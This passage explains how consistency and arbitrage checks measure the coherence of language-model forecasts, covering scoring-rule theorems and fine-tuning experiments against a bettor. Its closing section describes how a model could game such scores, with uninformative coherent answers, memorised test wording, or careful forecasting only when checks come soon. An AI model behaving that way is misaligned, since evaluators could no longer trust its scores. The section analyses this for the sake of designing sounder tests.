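More data or a larger model will not close the gap, because they only bring the answers closer to 70% and 30%. Training penalizes consistency here, since a model that assigned 50% in both styles would have an average loss of 0.69 where the text asserts or denies *φ*, compared with 0.61 for the model that assigns 70% and 30%. The loss is computed separately for each context and never compares two probabilities for the same claim.

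The size of the gap depends on how evenly the authors disagree. If the first author wrote 90% of the text and *ρ* is still 0.4, the answers are about 95% and 79%. The theorem covers only the ideal result of next-token training, and companies usually train their models further before releasing them. The gaps between formats that Dragonevskiy measured in small models fit the theorem, but Dragonevskiy points out that noticing a match afterwards does not test the theorem.

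An obvious objection is that the model has made no error. In this text, style is evidence about the author, and a good reasoner uses its evidence. The two prices are conditional probabilities given different information, so they don't have to agree.

Dragonevskiy accepts this as a description of the training text but replies that it no longer holds once people use the model to answer questions. The person asking chooses the language and format freely, and that choice has no bearing on whether *φ* is true. The two prices need to agree only across formats that the deployer has declared equivalent, and next-token training gives the model no information about which those are. Dragonevskiy describes the defect as a mismatch between imitating text and answering questions, and says that pointing it out is "not an accusation of Bayesian error".

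The reply works when two questions differ only in using a yes/no or a true/false format. It is weaker when they differ in wording or language, which can carry evidence. For example, asking "Has the merger closed yet?" rather than "Is there a merger?" suggests that the asker may already know of a merger. A tester can't make such questions equivalent by declaring them so. The tester can fairly demand equal prices only if the choice of format gives the forecaster no evidence about the answer, for instance because the tester chose it by tossing a coin and the forecaster knows this.

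Given that condition, a bettor can easily recognize the inconsistency, because the same question is asked twice, and bet on it by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher. The same bets work on every claim for which style predicts the answer. The remaining question is whether the bettor has the means to make them.

The operator of a forecasting service can usually remove differences in question format by converting every question to one standard format before it reaches the model. This requires no memory of earlier sessions. The model has less control within a single session, since it may not be able to detect how much the format has influenced its answer.

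Training can also reduce the gap. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a penalty equal to a bettor's profit, plus a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts. The average profit across two formats was 0.041 per unit staked, compared with 0.116 for a version trained only to answer the factual questions. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% and 83%. With the penalty for wrong probabilities alone, the profit was 0.137, so the improvement came from the profit penalty, which compares formats. A similar experiment on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, cut the profit from 0.125 to 0.061. The models were small and the claims simple, but the results suggest that the gap is not an unavoidable limit of such models.

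### Whether good joint answers remove the excuse

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, and far less coherent when they presented the events one at a time. It can evidently make 14 probabilities fit together, so the difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't excuse its incoherence in the second case.

But the single prompt also showed which other events mattered, so the forecaster could adjust each answer to fit the rest, and it normally lacks that help. Answers that are consistent within one prompt may still conflict with the answers to the next. A tester could check this by asking for the full list twice, in two formats, and betting across the two sets of answers.

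For many relations, though, a forecaster can stay consistent without remembering other sessions, as long as it always starts by estimating the same quantities. To forecast whether the bank will *not* cut rates, it can estimate the chance of a cut and subtract it from 1. To forecast one of the 14 events, it can estimate the probabilities of the four basic ranges of returns and add up the ones it needs. If every session arrives at the same four numbers, all 14 answers agree. This takes a little more work than estimating one event directly, and much less than searching for contradictions.

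It is less clear whether current models can do this reliably. Andrews and Sarkar's instruction to start from counted frequencies made the answers less coherent, perhaps because the model adjusted the frequencies differently depending on which event it was asked about. A more direct experiment would have the model write all 14 probabilities in every session and return only the one requested. If the contradictions nearly disappeared, the model could have avoided them before. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training models to reason through related events might make their single answers more coherent.

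A forecaster that answers related questions well together therefore loses most of its excuse for answering them inconsistently apart if it can reconstruct the related claims from the one question it has, as with negations and small sets of ranges. It keeps much more of that excuse when the related question is one of thousands and nothing in the current question points to it, because it may have had no practical way of bringing the two together.

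| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on a claim and 60% on its negation, in one session | Condemned | The first answer is in view, and avoiding the loss takes one subtraction |
| 48% and then 50% on the same question | Excused, within a stated tolerance | Removing random noise costs more than it is worth; a gap that always runs the same way has no such excuse |
| 25% on each possible last digit of an unknown prime factor | Excused | No known efficient method finds the digit |
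| 40% on each of those four digits | Condemned | A bettor gains 0.15 per unit staked without factoring anything |
| 25% on each digit for RSA-896, after September 2026 | Condemned if the forecaster could look up the factors | One multiplication confirms that the digit is 9 |
| 5% on P = NP, 2% on the collapse of the polynomial hierarchy | Condemned, if the gap persists | The proof is in textbooks, and P = NP is an obvious way for the collapse to happen |
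| One implication with a long unpublished proof | Excused | Nobody without the proof can tell that the bet is safe |
| The same kind of implication, again and again | Condemned once the forecaster has seen enough results | The pattern is visible without the proofs |
| 5% and 15% on one company under two names | Excused unless the forecaster knew or should have checked | Information is missing, and no amount of computing supplies it |
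| Different answers to one question in two equivalent formats | Condemned for the service as a whole; a single session has a partial excuse | The operator can standardise the format, but one session may not detect its influence |
| Contradictory answers in separate sessions, where either question suggests the other | Condemned if the model can work from the same estimates each time | Good joint answers show that it can do the arithmetic |
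| Contradictory answers to two questions among thousands | Excused | Nothing in either question points to the other |

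## Traders that bet on outcomes as well as on contradictions

A forecaster can avoid every contradiction and still give its users no information. One that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, though other questions would expose its contradictions. On the 14 stock-return events that Andrews and Sarkar used, a bettor could sell it a quarter of a share in each of the four return ranges, collect 50 cents and pay out 25. That guaranteed profit of 0.25 per share is higher than the average for any of the 15 models they tested. But a forecaster that always gives 25% to one range, 50% to any two and 75% to any three would get a perfect score without using any data on returns.

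A forecaster can pass a consistency check on any list of questions by inventing one complete story about the future and answering 100% or 0% according to what happens in it. The answers never conflict, because they all describe the same possible outcome. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, whom no bettor can beat by logic alone.

The traders in the logical induction criterion may also bet on how often claims of a certain kind turn out true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a desert city where it rains one day in 20. The deductive process reports the weather as it happens. A trader who sells one share a day for 50 cents, with each share paying $1 if it rains, gains 50 cents on each dry day and loses 50 cents on each wet one, for an average gain of 45 cents a day. The trader's net worth never falls below some fixed level and grows without limit,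 so the forecaster fails the criterion. If it had rained on half the days in no predictable pattern, the same forecasts would have passed.

A forecaster that is certain of rain every day is even easier to beat. The trader sells a share for $1, pays back $1 if it rains and keeps the money if it doesn't, so the trader risks nothing.

If a claim is never settled, a forecaster can stay at 50% on it, but can't let its probability approach 0% or 100% without becoming exploitable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader with $1 who buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. This trader never spends more than the dollar. But if the price approaches zero, the number of shares grows without limit, and each is worth $1 in the plausible worlds where the claim is true.

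The two main arbitrage scores count only guaranteed profit, so they leave these traders out.

### A hundred forecasts of 80%

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 independent questions, and 60 of the events happen. Any combination of answers was possible, so the prices were coherent and the arbitrage profit is zero. But a trader who sold one share in each event collected $80, paid out $60 and gained $20.

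If 80% had been the right probability every time, this trader's gain would have averaged zero, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = $4. A gain of $20 is five standard deviations above zero. The binomial probability that 60 or fewer of the events would happen is about four in a million.

The result is still convincing if the tester fixed 1,000 traders beforehand, each limited to one share per question. By a standard bound, the chance that any of them would gain $20 by luck is below 3%. (The $22 threshold for 1,000 traders allowed for any prices, and outcomes vary less at 80% than at 50%.)

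These figures depend heavily on the questions being independent. If the questions came in ten groups of ten, and all the questions in a group had the same answer, the standard deviation would be about $12.65, and correct forecasts would lose $20 or more about 12% of the time.

Traders are still needed even though the Brier score already penalises bad forecasts, because the trader's gain measures the part of the error that a simple strategy could have found. That part is what the bounded-trader standard is supposed to measure. The Brier score here is 0.28, but forecasting 60% every time would have scored 0.24, so most of the 0.28 comes from uncertainty that this forecaster may have had no way to remove. The trader who sells one share in everything would have gained nothing against those 60% forecasts.

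### Why these traders need a loss limit

The $20 was not guaranteed. If all 100 events had happened, the trader would have lost $20.

Over an unlimited series of questions, this risk helps to separate skill from luck. Suppose the 80% forecasts are right and the trader keeps selling one share per question. After *n* questions, luck will typically have moved the trader's total by about 40 × √*n* cents up or down. Given enough time, the total will almost certainly pass any given gain, and also any given loss. This isn't exploitation, because the trader's losses have no limit. If only 60% of the events happen, the trader gains 20 cents per question on average. That gain eventually outweighs the swings, so the trader exploits the forecaster: its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

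When answers come slowly, a trader's possible losses can grow without limit, even if the forecasts are badly wrong. If each answer takes years, a trader who sells a share every day will have thousands of unsettled shares, each of which could still lose 20 cents. The loss in the worst plausible world grows with the number of unsettled shares.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this with a trader that never holds more than one unsettled share in total. It counts a claim as unsettled until a quick computation confirms that the deductive process has settled it. The trader may have to skip most mispriced claims, but it still exploits a reasoner that keeps making the same mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to prove that a logical inductor's prices for unpredictable claims approach the frequency with which such claims are true.

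In a finite test, the tester could give each trader $1 and forbid any bet that could lose more than the trader has left. If the forecasts are right, the chance that a trader ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 5%, no matter how many questions the tester asks or when the tester stops. This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games. The tester could instead split $1 among several traders, and the same limit would apply to their combined money.

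In the 80% example, suppose the trader always sells five-eighths of a share for each dollar it has. It loses an eighth of its money each time an event happens and gains 50% each time one doesn't. After 100 events, of which 60 happened, a trader that started with $1 has about $3,700. If 80 had happened, as the forecaster expected, it would have about 8 cents.

The trader can raise its stakes like this only if each question is resolved before the next one opens. If all 100 questions are open at once, $1 covers possible losses on only a twentieth of a share in each, and the trader gains $1 when the same 60 events happen.

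### Repairing a contradiction lowers the total error

Outcome bets need answers. A contradiction, by contrast, shows that a forecast is less accurate than it could have been before any answer arrives.

Suppose one of two parties must win an election and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. Whoever wins, the squared error is 0.16 for the winner and 0.36 for the loser, a total of 0.52. The nearest coherent forecast, 50% for each, has a total squared error of 0.50 either way.

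*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and that no coherent forecast can be beaten this way.

For squared error, the proof is geometric. The probabilities in a forecast are the coordinates of a point. Each possible outcome is also a point, with coordinates of 0 and 1, and the coherent forecasts fill the solid shape that has those outcomes as its corners. Moving an incoherent forecast in a straight line to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner. This is because the shape has no dents, so all of it lies on or beyond the flat surface that meets the line at a right angle at that nearest point. The squared distance to a corner is the total squared error in that outcome, and it falls by at least the square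 of the distance moved. In the election, both prices move by 0.1, so the error must fall by at least 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and it falls by exactly 0.02.

The gain can be larger in some outcomes than in others. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 95% to one event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both. Switching to that forecast lowers the total error from 0.205 to 0.125 if both events happen, from 1.205 to 1.125 if neither does, and from 1.105 to 0.625 if only the broader one does.

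The theorem applies to any continuous *proper scoring rule*, meaning a rule under which forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating their real probability. Someone who believes 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 after saying 60% and 0.2425 after saying 65%. The plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't proper, because the same person could lower their expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by saying 65%. Repairing the 60/60 forecast also leaves its total penalty under this rule unchanged at 1. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which conditions the result needs.

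Each scoring rule has its own measure of which coherent forecast is nearest. Under the logarithmic rule, the guaranteed improvement from moving to that forecast equals Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage score, which is 0.041 for the 60/60 election.

Dragonevskiy shows that a forecaster that removes only the contradictions level-*k* traders detect can still lower its total squared error in every outcome. The forecasts that pass at level *k* also form a convex set that contains every possible outcome.

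But the guarantee covers only the total squared error. If party A wins, changing both forecasts from 60% to 50% raises the error on A from 0.16 to 0.25. The total still falls because the error on B falls by more, from 0.36 to 0.25.

### A forecaster that arbitrages itself

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to make a model's forecasts more consistent. Given a question, it generates logically related ones and asks the model for a probability on each. It treats these probabilities as prices, works out the coherent prices that a bettor would move them to, and returns the new price for the original question. For two wordings of the same question, the new price is the average of the two answers in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so answers of 70% and 40% become 55.5%.

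The revised forecasts can still conflict. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. The system answers the original question by combining the first two forecasts, which gives about 55%. It answers the rewording by combining the last two, which gives about 65%, so the two answers are still about 10 points apart. Applying the procedure to its own output can help, but for two-question checks each extra round doubles the number of forecasts needed.

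The researchers ran the system on GPT-4o mini, trying up to four rounds on three of their checks. Forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used, and additional rounds increased the improvement. Consistency improved most on negation, then on rewording, and least on the check that compares a forecast with a weighted average of conditional forecasts. Using negation and rewording together improved both. But the system did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on the other checks.

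This is compatible with the theorem, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the repaired forecasts and the theorem guarantees an improvement only in their total. The answer to the original question improves on average only if the related answers add information. If the model makes the same mistake on both wordings of a question, averaging the two answers does not remove it.

The possible gain from removing a contradiction is also small. If a forecaster answers the same question with 50% and 60%, moving both answers to 55% lowers the average squared error by 0.0025. By comparison, a forecaster that always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Most of a forecaster's error can therefore remain after fixing even an easily noticed ten-point contradiction.

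### Training a model against a bettor

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the bettor's profit as a training signal, since a linear program can compute it exactly without knowing any outcomes. Dragonevskiy's experiments, which adjusted only a small set of weights added to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, show that this can go wrong.

In the first experiment, four runs trained the model to answer factual questions correctly. Four more did the same but added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats. All runs lasted 1,000 steps. The penalty did not depend on whether the traded claims were true.

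The penalty removed almost all of the contradictions between claims and their negations, but average accuracy fell, and the runs differed widely. One run became coherent and stayed accurate, getting 85.5% of new facts right and 97.5% of questions that required chaining two comparisons. In two others, accuracy on the chained questions fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse: the model either gave about 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but mostly unrelated to the truth.

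Predd and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. Suppose a model gives 90% to a true claim and 20% to its negation. The nearest coherent answers are 85% and 15%, which lower the total squared error from 0.05 to 0.045. Answers of 50% and 50% raise the error to 0.50, but the bettor makes zero profit against either coherent pair. The theorem guarantees that a better coherent forecast exists, but not that training against a bettor will lead to it.

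The next experiment added a Brier penalty on traded claims whose truth was known, but not on claims about invented objects. It also lowered the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3. Ten runs used the two penalties and ten did not. The results were much better, as the table shows. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand, and eight was the minimum needed to pass.

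| Training | Median profit on a claim and its negation | New facts correct | Chained questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only (4 runs) | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and bettor's profit (4 runs) | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment (10 runs) | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, bettor's profit and Brier penalty (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |
| The same, with a learned trader (4 runs) | 0.000 | 84% | 74% |

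The Brier penalty may not be the only reason for the improvement. The second experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, which could have prevented some collapses. Reducing the weight on profit seems less important, because four further runs with the original weight of 1 also worked.

Training only on facts made the model less consistent about groups of three comparisons, such as which of three things is tallest. The bettor's average profit on these groups rose from 0.004 to 0.020. When the model was trained with both penalties, the profit fell to 0.0015, although the bettor had never traded on such groups during training.

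For the last row of the table, Dragonevskiy replaced the exact bettor with the small network, which had to learn which pairs of claims were worth betting on. The model became just as consistent, but its accuracy on chained questions was lower and varied more between runs. A bettor that can find logical relations on its own would still be useful for real forecasting questions.

Another comparison removed the bettor and kept the Brier penalty. The median profit on negations was then 0.118, compared with 0.282 for facts-only training and 0.0015 with both penalties. The improvement over facts-only training makes sense, because a model that learns to give 100% to a true claim and 0% to its negation also learns to make the two probabilities sum to 100%. The Brier penalty alone did not improve consistency across formats.

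The method was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It cut the profit on negations from 0.118 to zero and roughly halved the profit across formats, but one of the four runs got only 51% of new facts right, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Halving the weight on profit fixed the problem in two new runs, and raising the weight on the Brier penalty fixed it in two more. Two runs of each change are too few to show that either works reliably.

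Dragonevskiy also moved each pair of the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent prices. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% on claims and their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% on claims in two wordings. The drop is consistent with the theorem, which concerns squared error, not the number of answers on the right side of 50%. If a model gives 55% and 35% to a true claim in two wordings, moving both to 45% lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605 but puts both answers below 50%.

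### Questions that resolve years ahead

Consistency scores are most attractive for questions about the distant future, because nobody can check the answers yet. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028.

Such a score proves that some error was avoidable, but the amount can be tiny. A profit of 0.008, about what Andrews and Sarkar found for distant stock returns, implies that the total squared error on the 14 questions is at least 0.008², or 0.000064, higher than it needed to be. The forecasts could otherwise be excellent or worthless. Any stronger conclusion must rely on the correlations between consistency and accuracy on resolved questions, which may not hold for questions about 2040.

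A trader who bets on changes in price doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster lowers its probabilities for a group of claims about 2040 by five points every year, whatever the news. A trader can sell a share in each claim now, buy it back a year later for 5 cents less and keep the difference whether or not the claim turns out true. A tester could find this habit within a few years. But this trader can't profit from a forecaster that never changes its probabilities, so the test doesn't detect dogmatism.

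### How a model could game the score

The simplest way to get a good consistency score is to give uninformative answers that fit together, and in Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs, training produced this without anyone intending it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their score could learn to do well on it without forecasting any better. They suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or training an opponent to pick the checks the model is most likely to fail. Both make it harder to prepare for particular checks, but neither works against a model that answers everything from one invented story, because its answers don't contradict each other.

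A model can also learn the wording of the test. Dragonevskiy tested the trained Phi-3.5 model with a Russian phrase for negation that had not appeared in training. The median profit was 0.005, far below the 0.126 for a version trained without the bettor. With the familiar phrase, the trained model's figure was almost exactly zero. Most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase, but some of it depended on the wording.

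Adding questions with known outcomes, and traders that bet on those outcomes, would penalise uninformative answers, but a model could then forecast carefully only when its forecasts will soon be checked. The tester can't prevent this by hiding the date, because a model can't answer a question about 2040 without being given the year.

Consistency checks can partly close this gap by tying distant questions to near ones. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability of happening by 2040, it must also give it zero probability of happening by 2027. A trader can then take free shares in many such 2027 claims and soon see which ones pay. A forecaster that gives honest probabilities for 2027 therefore can't give lower ones for 2040. It can still give any higher probability, because even 100% by 2040 is consistent with any probability for 2027.
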